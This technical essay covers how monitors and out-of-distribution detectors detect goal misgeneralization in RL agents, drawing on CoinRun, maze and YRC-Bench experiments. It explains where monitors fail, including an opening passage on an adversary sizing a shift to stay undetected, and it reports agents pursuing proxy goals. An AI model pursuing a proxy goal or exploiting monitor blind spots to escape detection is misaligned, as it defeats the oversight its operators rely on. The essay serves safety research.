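Ramtin and colleagues consider an adversary who chooses the size of the shift to stay hidden. They define damage as the shift multiplied by the detection delay. A large shift does harm quickly but is soon caught, and a tiny one does little harm even though it lasts longer. The greatest damage comes from a shift on the order of 1/√γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 10,000. In goal misgeneralization, the harm per episode doesn't depend on how far the monitor's score moves. The agent misses the coin in every episode where the coin is out of its way, whether the score moves by a standard deviation or not at all, so a smaller shift in the score means more missed coins before the alarm.

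### When nobody knows what the change will look like

All of this assumes the designers know f1. A factory engineer may know how a worn machine drifts, but designers who knew which situations would expose a proxy goal could have added them to the training levels. A monitor is therefore most useful against changes that nobody described in advance.

The obvious shortcut is to guess. Suppose the designers tune CUSUM to a shift of δ standard deviations when the true shift is μ. After the change, the total climbs only if μ is more than half of δ. With Δ = μ − δ/2 and b = h/δ, Siegmund's approximation for the average time to an alarm is

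(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²).

A monitor tuned to 0.5 takes about 1,490 episodes to detect a shift of 0.1, against 605 for one tuned correctly. Tuning too low adds less delay, since a monitor tuned to 0.1 detects a shift of 0.5 in about 87 episodes instead of 49. Getting the direction wrong is the worst mistake. If the designers expect the score to rise by 0.1 and it falls by 0.1, the average wait is about 3.7 million episodes, far longer than the wait for a false alarm. A score that measures how unusual the images look could well fall, for instance if the new levels are plainer than the training levels. Running a second CUSUM for downward shifts solves this, but both need higher thresholds to keep the combined run length at 10,000, which raises the delay modestly, from 605 to about 730 episodes.

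A more general method, the generalized likelihood ratio, tries every f1 in a family of possible distributions and uses the one that best fits the recent data. Lorden showed that for many standard families, including normal distributions with an unknown mean, this method achieves the same limit of log(γ)/KL(f1, f0) as when f1 is known in advance. This holds for every f1 in the family as false alarms become rare.

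At realistic run lengths it can cost a lot. If K separate numbers describe the change and all are unknown, then according to Halme and Koivunen the worst-case delay multiplied by the KL divergence is at least about

log γ + (K/2) log log γ,

apart from a constant. With γ = 10,000, the first term is 9.2. The second is 1.1 for a single unknown number and 111 for a hundred. The omitted constant makes these figures rough, but they show how the cost of searching for the change can exceed the cost of confirming it.

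It can help to know roughly how many data streams a change will affect. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams in which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 shifted, with the same total KL divergence each time. Methods designed to look for a few affected streams did best when only one shifted, and lost their advantage as that number grew. A method that pulls its estimates together, so that faint shifts in many streams reinforce each other, did better as more streams shifted. The moved cheese is a small, local change, so it calls for the first kind of method. But a designer who expects such changes already knows a good deal about f1, and the same monitor would be slow to detect a gradual dimming of the whole image.

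The generalized method also takes a lot of computation, usually more as the stream gets longer, so engineers limit it to a window of recent observations. Wang and Xie say the window must be at least log(γ)/KL(f1, f0), calculated for the smallest change worth detecting. For the noisy score, that is about 1,840 episodes. The longest window in Almansour and Tonguz's experiments with aerial photographs was 64 images. Over that window, a shift of 0.1 standard deviation would move the average by only 0.8 of its standard error, which could easily happen by chance.

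The theory usually takes f0 as known, on the assumption that data from normal operation are plentiful. Detecting small shifts requires a lot of these data. With 30 reference episodes, the standard error of the average score is 0.18 standard deviation, nearly twice the shift the monitor is meant to detect. If the designers set the reference mean 0.1 standard deviation too low, ordinary data look exactly like the change, and false alarms come about every 600 episodes instead of every 10,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 reference episodes.

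For raw images, even writing down f0 and f1 is difficult. In *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2023) note that many machine-learning models give probabilities only up to an unknown constant, which quickly becomes impractical to calculate as the number of dimensions grows. In one of their examples, ordinary CUSUM could not run in a reasonable time with just four dimensions. They also cite evidence that the probabilities learned by one class of image models fail to distinguish one image collection from another. Their alternative replaces the log-likelihood ratio with a quantity based on how steeply the log-probability changes around each observation, which doesn't depend on the unknown constant. But the method still requires a guess at f1, the distribution of the data after the change.

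Most practical monitors compress each image or episode into a single score and test that score. The KL divergence between the scores can never exceed that between the full observations, and it can be far smaller. On the same levels with the coin moved, the divergence is 3.82 per episode for a monitor that checks the coin and 0.005 for the one with the noisy score. Choosing the wrong score can slow detection much more than choosing the wrong statistical test.

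### When observations depend on each other and on the agent

Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so they are far from independent. If the designers apply the rule of two sightings in a row to frames instead of episodes, a single level with the coin in the middle will usually set off the alarm, because the coin will appear there in many consecutive frames. Since 1% of ordinary episodes have such levels, the average run length falls from 10,100 episodes to about 100.

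Treating a whole episode as one observation avoids this problem in CoinRun, where the software generates each level separately. It doesn't work for an agent that learns in one unbroken run, like the one that cut down its forest. There the monitor has to compare each observation with a prediction based on the earlier ones. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that if the average evidence per observation from these comparisons settles at a constant value after the change, Lorden's bound still holds under some further conditions, with that value in place of the KL divergence. The theory also assumes that the data switch abruptly from f0 to f1, but the forest thinned gradually.

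That agent caused the change itself, which affects the choice of criterion. Many statisticians considered Lorden's worst case too pessimistic and preferred to average over the history before the change. In *Sequential change detection revisited*, Moustakides (2008) replied that the milder criteria assume the timing of the change is unrelated to earlier observations. He argued that Lorden's criterion is more suitable when those observations carry information about whatever triggers the change. An agent whose growing skill uses up its surroundings fits that description well. Moustakides also warned that simulations in which the experimenter picks the time of change arbitrarily favor monitors that rely on the timing being unrelated to the data. A benchmark that introduces a fault at a preset step has this bias, and may make such monitors look faster than they would be with an agent that causes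 its own shift.

The agent's actions also determine how much evidence reaches the monitor. In controlled sensing, a branch of the theory, the monitor chooses what to measure next. A good strategy is to estimate the likely change, then pick the measurement with the largest KL divergence for that change. In deployment, the agent makes that choice instead, for reasons unrelated to detection. In the CoinRun example with the permeable wall, evidence of the new rule came only when the agent walked into the wall. If the agent had turned back earlier each time, the KL divergence would have stayed near zero, however large the change in the rules.

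### Many agents, many alarms

If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with its own monitor and an average run length of 10,000 episodes, it will get one false alarm for every ten episodes that each copy plays. To get only one per 10,000 episodes played by each copy, every monitor needs an average run length of 10 million episodes. Because delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, the monitor that checks the coin can meet this requirement and still detect a change quickly. Requiring four sightings in a row gives it a run length of about 100 million episodes and a delay of 5.2 episodes. For the noisy score, the delay rises from 605 episodes to about 1,960.

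If all 1,000 copies encounter the change at the same moment, the company can detect it much faster by pooling their scores. The evidence adds up across copies, so the KL divergence rises from 0.005 for one episode to 5 for a round of 1,000, and the delay shrinks to about two rounds. This advantage disappears if only one copy is affected, because the average score across all copies then moves by about 0.003 of its own standard deviation, less than the smallest nonzero shift in the table. As a compromise, the company can run a separate CUSUM for each copy and raise an alarm when their sum is high. Halme and Koivunen report that this works well even when the change reaches the affected streams at different times.

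Operators who respond to each copy separately may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. Controlling this rate in every possible case is very demanding. Halme and Koivunen show that if no copy ever changes, the probability of any alarm ever occurring must stay below the chosen limit, which makes the average run length infinite. Known methods achieve this by raising their thresholds over time, so a change late in a deployment can go undetected for a long time. Designers can relax the requirement by assuming a probability distribution for the time of change and controlling the false discovery rate only on average over it. They must then estimate in advance how often such changes happen, which they cannot do from the staged demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

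## Can the monitor see the feature that separates the two goals?

At a fixed false-alarm rate, a monitor's detection delay depends on how far a change moves its score. Most out-of-distribution detectors compute their score from the trained network's outputs or internal activations, but the network may have learned to ignore the feature that separates the intended goal from the proxy goal. A monitor that uses the raw input avoids this problem, though that input also contains a lot of irrelevant variation.

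### How the detectors compute their scores

Researchers developed most of these detectors for image classifiers. A classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, written e(x). Its last layer turns the features into one number for each class c, the logit f_c(x), and then into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k).

An agent that plays a game from images works in much the same way, with actions in place of classes.

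One family of detectors measures how confident the output is. The simplest uses the maximum probability, max p_c, and raises an alarm when it is low. Another uses the entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. A third uses the energy, −log Σ exp(f_c), which also rises when all the logits fall together. For example, logits of (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) give the same probabilities, with a maximum of 0.987, so the first two scores are the same for both, but the energies are about −10 and −2.

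Another family measures distance in the space of features. The Mahalanobis score is

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

which is the formula from the spacecraft experiment, applied to features. It has a separate average μ_c for each class c, and Σ records how features vary within classes. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network φ to squeeze the training data into a small region around a fixed point a, by making the average of ‖φ(x) − a‖² as small as possible. The score of a new input is its own squared distance from a. The input to φ can be the raw image or the agent's features.

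The last family uses a generative model, which learns the probability density p(x) of the training images. The score is −log p(x), so an image scores high when the model assigns it a low density.

### The argument from lost information

There is a simple argument that detectors reading the agent's features or outputs may be useless against goal misgeneralization. It has two premises:

1. Processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions.
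2. Training on reward gives an agent no reason to encode a distinction that never affected its reward.

If both hold, a monitor that receives only the agent's features or outputs may have nothing to detect, even if the change is obvious in the image.

The claim about processing is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. If Z = e(X) is the processed version of an image X, the divergence splits into two parts:

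KL for X = KL for Z + average KL for X given Z.

The last term is the evidence that processing destroys. It can't be negative, so the divergence for Z can't exceed that for X. In the earlier CoinRun example, the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of episodes before the change and 90% after it. A monitor that reads the coin's position correctly gets a divergence of 3.82 per episode. If the features instead misreport the position 40% of the time, the monitor reads "away from the end" in 40.2% of episodes before the change and 58% after it. The divergence is then 0.064, about a sixtieth of the original, and no later calculation can restore the lost evidence.

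The theorem only limits the best possible monitor, though. Real detectors are far from optimal, and a crude score computed from good features can easily outperform the same score computed from pixels.

### Does training really discard the coin?

Training on reward tends to discard information irrelevant to the goal, but it doesn't always do so. A network with random weights already passes on much of its input, and training doesn't necessarily erase the parts that turn out to be useless. A feature irrelevant to the goal may also be useful for another purpose, such as avoiding a collision. The tendency should be weaker in language models, which learn to predict text about almost everything.

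*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a version of the claim under strict conditions. Suppose an image has two statistically independent parts and the training task depends on only one of them. If the network keeps everything the task requires and as little else as possible, its features contain no information about the other part. A detector built on those features can then do no better than chance at detecting changes confined to that part.

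CoinRun doesn't meet these conditions. Real networks don't compress their input as far as the theorem requires, and in training the coin and the end of the level were perfectly correlated rather than independent. Even a network that compressed its input that far could track either one. Moving the coin would change its features if it tracked the coin but not if it tracked the end wall, and the theorem doesn't determine which it would track.

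Still, the experiments in the same paper show how much the training task matters. Yang, Yu and Desell set aside a quarter of the classes in an image collection as unfamiliar and trained on the rest. One network learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. On photographs of faces, where the classes were facial expressions, detectors using its features had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55. A classifier trained on the expression labels reached 0.71 using only its maximum probability. Matching copies of a picture requires telling faces apart, which a network can do without registering their expressions. The same unlabeled method did well when the unfamiliar images came from a different collection. An agent learns from reward instead of labels, but in the original CoinRun training the reward was the same for both goals, so it couldn't teach the agent to tell them apart.

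Studies of the agents themselves give mixed evidence. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. They reduced the activity of one middle layer to 16 patterns and labeled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One label was "coin". This seems to contradict the premise, since the agent could have managed with the end of the level alone. But every coin in training stood at the end, so those patches can't show whether the pattern would respond to a coin elsewhere.

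Langosco and colleagues tested the coin's influence more directly. In the 950 images mentioned earlier, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate of future reward, which was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. A monitor that tracked this estimate would have had almost no sign that the coin had moved.

This doesn't prove that the coin was missing from the features. The critic and the actor are separate branches of one shared network, and the shared part could encode the coin even if that doesn't affect the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they caution that the coin may have mattered somewhat. In the agent that Hilton and colleagues studied, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown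 shape in the background resembled a coin. That shape was next to a wall. Hilton's agent also trained on a slightly different version of the game, for about ten times as many steps as Langosco's.

Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the information is absent. When Hilton's team edited their network to disable the pattern it used to detect buzzsaws, buzzsaws ended 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

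The maze-running mouse is the clearest case of an agent that encodes what it sometimes ignores. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues overwrote the 11 cheese-tracking channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the point where the paths split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. A monitor reading those channels would have had plenty of information about the cheese. But this mouse had trained with cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, so tracking the cheese's location had been useful.

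Slightly varying the coin's position during training can also prevent the failure. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins throughout the level. The training that makes an agent's features informative to a monitor therefore also makes the monitor less necessary. The mouse in Mini and colleagues' study is a partial exception, because its features tracked the cheese but it still passed the cheese by in many mazes.

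### How much do classifiers' features leave out?

With image classifiers, researchers can estimate how much of a detector's error comes from missing information. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* for four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using correctly labeled features of each. Real detectors lack this advantage because the unfamiliar images aren't available in advance. On the harder image collections, the oracle still couldn't cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

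Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, because their oracle is a linear classifier, which can only divide the features with a flat boundary. A more flexible classifier might find a difference that the oracle misses, but a detector trained without the unfamiliar images is unlikely to find it.

A detector may miss unfamiliar inputs even when the model's features contain the information needed to detect them. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the directions in feature space that best distinguished them from familiar ones, then computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar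 images will appear.

In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and the network had never needed to tell a cat from a dog. Similarly, the CoinRun agent had never needed to tell a coin from the end of a level.

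Detectors that use a model's output lack any information its features have lost, and they also confuse uncertainty about which output to choose with unfamiliarity of the input. An ordinary photograph with several objects in it can make a classifier uncertain which of its known classes to choose, while a striped texture unlike anything in training can leave it confident. Li and colleagues found that the maximum-probability detector missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 networks and three collections of such images, at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar ones. An agent's uncertainty is likewise about which action to take. A difficult jump in an ordinary level may make it uncertain, but an agent that has learned to go right has no reason to be uncertain when the coin is in the middle of the level.

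Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- **Scale.** Larger networks trained on more varied data detected unfamiliar images better, but slowly. On the hardest collection, even the largest network tested left the oracle with an error (1 minus its AUROC) of over 5%, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle. Some networks improved abruptly because their earlier training had included the supposedly unfamiliar classes.
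- **Ensembles.** An ensemble trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right weights, which shrinks as training data accumulate, although unfamiliar images don't become any less unfamiliar. In a related test that averaged over many possible last layers, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Examples of the unfamiliar.** Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the examples in training resembled those in the test. A network that had cups and skyscrapers as its examples could recognize bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

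The objection to ensembles is especially strong for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' failures were consistent across several random seeds, so an ensemble of these agents would mostly agree on running past the coin. Disagreement should be more useful in the color-and-shape mazes, where agents that differed only in their seed went for different objects.

### What can defenders of these detectors say?

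A detector that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually flags the same inputs as one that measures the right thing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods sometimes achieve reasonable results on standard tests, and that training on many classes helps. Such results are the main evidence for the detectors, and much of that evidence predates Li and colleagues' critique.

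In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) defend using only a classifier's output probabilities to detect unfamiliar images. They fit an isolation forest to all of the probabilities, not just the largest. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one point from the rest, with unusual points needing few. They report better detection than established methods, especially for classifiers that were not very accurate. Their key assumption is that unfamiliar images leave a classifier undecided. This is plausible when a network trained on cats and dogs receives pictures of house numbers, but it fails when the unfamiliar image contains the cue that the network relies on.

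*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) tests that harder case, the closest parallel in image classification to a proxy goal. In one of its datasets, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water, so the network can do well by relying on the background. When the network was then given scenes of water or land with neither kind of bird, it classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

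The researchers varied how often the background matched the bird in training. When it matched half the time, and so gave no clue about the bird, the energy detector missed 60% of the birdless scenes. When it matched 90% of the time, the detector missed 74%. It also missed more unrelated images. In one collection of these, the share missed rose from 20% to 57%.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each of three detectors missed, again at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. The Gram detector records how features vary together in the network. "Same cue" means the unfamiliar images contained the misleading cue from training, such as the water.

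| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Maximum probability | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Same cue | 43% | 15% | 4% |
| Colored digits | Unrelated | 3% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Birds | Same cue | 75% | 69% | 58% |
| Birds | Unrelated | 48% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Faces, by hair color | Same cue | 84% | 79% | 81% |
| Faces, by hair color | Unrelated | 23% | 2% | 3% |

These results support using features instead of outputs, as Ming and colleagues recommend. The improvement is very large for unrelated images but much smaller for photographs with the misleading cue, where even the better detectors missed more than half. The colored digits are an exception, since the Gram detector caught nearly all of them. So a misleading cue doesn't always defeat a detector, but a good score on unrelated images is weak evidence that a detector will handle one well.

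### When the monitor works on raw images

A monitor can work directly on the input instead of on the agent's features. The input contains all the available information about the coin, but the coin may still have little effect on a general-purpose score.

A CoinRun image has 64 × 64 pixels with three color values each, or 12,288 numbers. Suppose for simplicity that in ordinary play these numbers vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Mahalanobis score is then the sum of their squares, which averages 12,288 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 12,288), or 157. If a coin appears in an unusual place, covering 16 pixels and raising each of their 48 values by one standard deviation, the score rises by 48 on average, or only 0.31 of its standard deviation. A score that summed the squares of just those 48 values would rise by almost five of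 its standard deviations.

In this example, the KL divergence is 24 for the full image and about 0.05 for the overall score, so computing the score discards nearly all the evidence of the shift. Real pixels also depend on each other, so the monitor would need to estimate how every pair of values varies together, which takes about 75 million numbers for images of this size.

Generative models have a similar problem, because they learn the whole distribution of the data, including differences nobody cares about. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will therefore give every dog a much higher anomaly score than any cat. In the maze, an unusual arrangement of walls could likewise get a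 higher anomaly score than a misplaced piece of cheese.

Modeling ordinary data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection of unfamiliar data. Suppose both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for ordinary data and 2 for unfamiliar data. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a detector that uses this density flags them equally, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the mean far below zero ranks higher values as more unusual, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible. A detector needs the ratio of the two densities, and p(x) is only one of them. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice when they made one model of ImageNet features fit the data less well and its detection steadily improved. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting that textures were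 unfamiliar, and it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions although it had never trained on them.

One remedy is to model the harmless variation separately. Diers and Pigorsch describe a method by Ren and colleagues that splits the density of an image into a meaningful part and a background part, p(x) = p(x_S) · p(x_B), and uses two models to tell them apart. If walls counted as background and cheese did not, the monitor might detect the misplaced cheese. But someone has to decide what counts as background, and the right choice depends on which goals the agent might have confused.

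Another option is to use prediction errors as the score, as the best monitor in the spacecraft experiment did. This removes much of the harmless variation, since a wall that is there now will be there in the next frame, but it removes the coin for the same reason. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that disturbances that persist over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens, may barely affect how one state leads to the next. Leading detectors failed to identify these disturbances in its tests. A detector that computed a wide range of statistics from the recent history of each measurement, and used isolation forests to find unusual values, did much better. Using many statistics makes the monitor less likely to miss the relevant feature, but it also adds irrelevant ones.

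A monitor can also use features from a network trained on broader data than the agent's game. Yang, Yu and Desell tested a detector built on a network trained on captioned pictures. When they held out some car models as unfamiliar, its best version had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the classifier trained on car labels. For dishes of food it reached 0.85, compared with 0.79, but for facial expressions it reached only 0.59. The captions had often named cars and foods, whereas a picture captioned "angry" might show a fist. Such a network could well recognize a coin that the agent's own features omit. It is less likely to have learned that a coin belongs at the end of the level, so the monitor would still have to learn that from the agent's training data.

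## What happened when monitors were tested on an agent with the wrong goal?

The most direct test so far used the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. Trinh and colleagues attached detectors to it and let an expert choose the agent's next move whenever a detector raised an alarm. Every detector improved the agent's results, but none clearly did better than calling the expert at random.

### The agent, the expert and the detectors

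Trinh's team trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places, and used it to stand in for a supervisor who knows what to do. They then ran the first agent on levels with the coin in random places, using 1,000 level seeds for each experiment. At each step, the expert's action replaced the agent's if the detector's score crossed its threshold.

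The agent earned the usual 10 points for reaching the coin. The experimenters set no penalty for asking for help, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they recorded the share of steps on which the agent asked for help, and compared methods when they asked equally often.

Five detectors used the agent's choice of action, which it picks at random at each step according to the probabilities it computes. Their scores were the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action picked, that action's logit, and the entropy. The other two used Deep SVDD, the distance-based method, one on the raw image and the other on the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. The experimenters expected a high anomaly score as soon as a coin appeared in mid-level.

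The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. They tried many percentiles so they could compare the detectors at every frequency of requests, from rare to constant.

### Most alarms came at the wall

All five action-based scores did better than the agent playing alone, even when requests for help were very rare, and there was no significant difference between them. This is a low bar because the agent ignores the coin and the expert goes for it, so replacing some of the agent's actions with the expert's should help no matter when it happens.

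The agent asked for help at the wrong time, most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in mid-level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it asks at the wall because the level has not ended with the usual reward. A simpler possibility is that the agent had almost no experience of standing there, because in training the coin stood beside the wall and ended the level. This explanation doesn't require the agent to detect a missing reward. The request would then be a correct response to an unfamiliar situation, but that situation arises only after the agent has missed the coin. An agent that misses the coin may also stay at the wall until time runs out, which gives it many more steps in which to ask.

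Help at the wall is also less useful because the coin may be far behind and the expert controls only one step at a time. Unless the detector keeps firing, the agent can turn around and run back to the wall. Trinh and colleagues propose that future work give the expert control for longer periods.

A threshold that flagged p% of steps in ordinary levels also flagged very nearly p% of steps in the levels with moved coins. If the two rates are equal at every threshold, the AUROC for telling the two sets of steps apart is 0.5, the same as guessing. A stream monitor that counted these alarms would have found almost no increase after the coin moved. However, even a good detector need not flag many more steps in the new levels, because most of them look ordinary. If alarms were more frequent than usual at the wall, they must have been less frequent than usual over the rest of the level, where the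 coin was. A monitor that recorded where the alarms occurred could then have noticed the cluster at the wall.

### Why asking at random did so well

Trinh's team also tested a random baseline, which ignores the game and asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. It significantly outperformed the five action-based scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The methods were compared at equal rates of asking for help, so the baseline's advantage didn't come from asking more often.

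Asking at random won because it spread the requests out. Suppose the coin is within reach for 20 steps and the agent asks for help at random on 10% of steps. The chance of at least one request in that time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. One expert move may not be enough to collect the coin, but requests earlier in the level can also put the agent on a better path. If an action-based score triggers most of its requests at the wall, the agent misses these chances to get help.

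Deep SVDD barely beat the action-based scores when it used raw images, but it did better with the agent's features. The version that used features triggered requests for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action-based scores could therefore come entirely from earlier requests, which random timing also produces, rather than from better detection.

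Trinh and colleagues answer "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but note substantial weaknesses in current methods. That is a fair assessment of asking for help, though the expert accounts for most of the benefit. The detectors only tied with random requests on reward, so the reward results are no evidence that they detected anything. Their scores may still contain some information, since the alarms at the wall were responses to something real.

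### Two controllers trained on the test levels

To see how much better a detector could have done, the researchers trained two controllers on the levels with moved coins. At each step, a controller chooses whether the agent or the expert acts, and it learns from the game's reward which choice works better. One received the raw image and the other the agent's features. Neither is a usable monitor, because designers who had the test levels could train the agent on them instead.

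Both controllers did far better than every detector and the random baseline. They also outperformed the expert playing alone. The paper doesn't explain why, but the expert presumably makes mistakes, and a controller can learn which of the two agents handles a given situation better.

The controllers reached these scores in different ways:

| Controller's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent | Where it tended to ask |
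|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps | When the coin appeared in mid-level |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps | Near ledges |

The image controller asked for help only when there was a coin, and on just 11.4% of those steps. It may still not have missed most coins, because a few steps of help may be enough to collect one. If the coin were present on a fifth of all steps, this controller would ask for help on about 2% of steps and the other controller on about 12%. Its results show that the image contains enough information to time requests well, and that a network can learn to use that information when trained with a suitable reward. Deep SVDD received the same images but was not trained with such a reward, and it did no better than asking at random.

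The feature controller asked for help less than half as often when the coin was present. It asked near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that its requests don't depend on the coin's location. They found that many of the coins in the controller's training levels were on ledges, so getting help there is a good way to collect coins without detecting them. From this they infer that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence, which would explain why detectors that rely on the agent's internal state fail.

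The figures support the narrower conclusion that this controller didn't use the coin as a reason to ask. If requests were unrelated to the coin, the two rates should be about equal, but one is more than twice the other. The ledge explanation doesn't obviously account for this difference. If coins are often on ledges and the controller asks near ledges, we might expect more requests when a coin is present. Perhaps the levels have many more ledges without coins, or perhaps the features carry a little information about the coin, which the controller learned to use as a reason not to ask. Request rates averaged over whole levels can't distinguish these possibilities.

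Once the controller was earning a high reward by asking at ledges, training also gave it no particular incentive to detect the coin. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's features, using levels with the position labeled. If a flexible classifier also failed at every layer, that would be strong evidence that the network doesn't represent the coin's position. Trinh and colleagues examined only the second-to-last layer, and the network might register the coin in an earlier layer and then discard it.

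### A score that rewards early help

The feature controller earned far more reward than any detector, although coins didn't prompt its requests for help. High reward, the experiment's measure of success, therefore doesn't show that a method detects the conflict between going right and getting the coin. It may only show that the method gets help with difficult jumps, which addresses capability failures.

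A test of detection would record the steps at which the first alarm came and the agent passed the coin in each level. It would also mix ordinary levels with altered ones, whereas every level in Trinh's test came from the new distribution. The random baseline would still be useful, because any method can get an early alarm by raising alarms often. A detector would have to raise more alarms before the agent passes the coin than random requests do at the same false-alarm rate.

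The evidence also comes from a single game, where the change that matters covers only a few pixels. Raw-image detectors might do better with the yellow gem and the red line but no better with the misleading partner. The 1,000 seeds varied the levels but not the agent's training, so we can't tell from them whether another agent's features would have been more informative. The mouse that tracked the cheese in its maze gives some reason to think they might have been.

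All seven detectors also judged each step separately. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* criticizes this practice in research on agents. In its experiments, adding a CUSUM rule, which accumulates evidence across steps, to the isolation-forest detector described earlier significantly reduced the number of steps needed to raise an alarm. The anomalies in those experiments didn't set two goals in conflict, so the result doesn't show that accumulating evidence would have helped in the coin experiment. The equal alarm rates suggest that a running total of the action-based scores might have accumulated very little evidence.

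### Nineteen more environments

Several of the same researchers later built a much larger benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). As before, a rule decides at each step whether the agent or an expert acts. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the benchmark's first version, which compared 23 methods in 19 environments. The researchers trained and evaluated more than 2,600 control-sharing policies. Three of the environments are small grid worlds, 11 are video games from the collection that includes CoinRun, and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm.

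This time, each step with the expert in control carries a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step, and the final score covers values of α from 0 to 1. For example, an expert that earns 10 points in an average level of 200 steps averages 0.05 points per step. With α = 0.5, each request deducts 0.025 points, and asking on all 200 steps deducts half the reward. With α = 1, handing over the whole task earns about zero on average, so a rule that asks constantly can't do well at every value of α.

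The researchers also had to choose thresholds without using the expert or the test environments. They did this on the training tasks, using the normal agent in place of the expert and a deliberately weakened copy in place of the agent that needed help. The weakened copy received half the usual training in the games and grid worlds, and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. This method worked well by the benchmark's own standard, and using the true test conditions instead improved results noticeably in only two environments, one of which was CoinRun. But the weakened copy fails because it lacks skill, so a threshold that works well for it may be wrong for an agent that skillfully jumps past the coin.

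No method won consistently, and even the most successful ones came first in only three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a frequency tuned in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, so its strong result in CoinRun was not specific to that game or to free help.

Confidence scores based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, the reverse of the order in Trinh's experiment. This ranking is weak evidence, because the published version revises the claim and Deep SVDD ran with its software's default settings. In the first version's main text, the detector also hands over control when an input is far from the training data, but the appendix gives the opposite rule, which may only be a slip in the write-up.

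In three environments, confidence scores and Deep SVDD came close to controllers trained on the test tasks. One of these is a grid world where falling into lava is fatal. According to Danesh and colleagues, the agent there is confident on open ground and uncertain near the edge, so its uncertainty coincides with the danger. The CoinRun agent has no such uncertainty when it runs past a coin. In the robot tasks, every controller trained on the test tasks beat every practical method, by more than 20% in four of the five tasks.

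The benchmark result most clearly linked to the missing coin is that, in 15 of the 19 environments, controllers trained on the test tasks did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid worlds, where observations are simple and the agent's features already contain most of what matters. This agrees with Trinh's finding that the image controller asked about the coin at the right times. Raw images may not help a detector without access to the test tasks, since Trinh's version of Deep SVDD did worse with images than with features.

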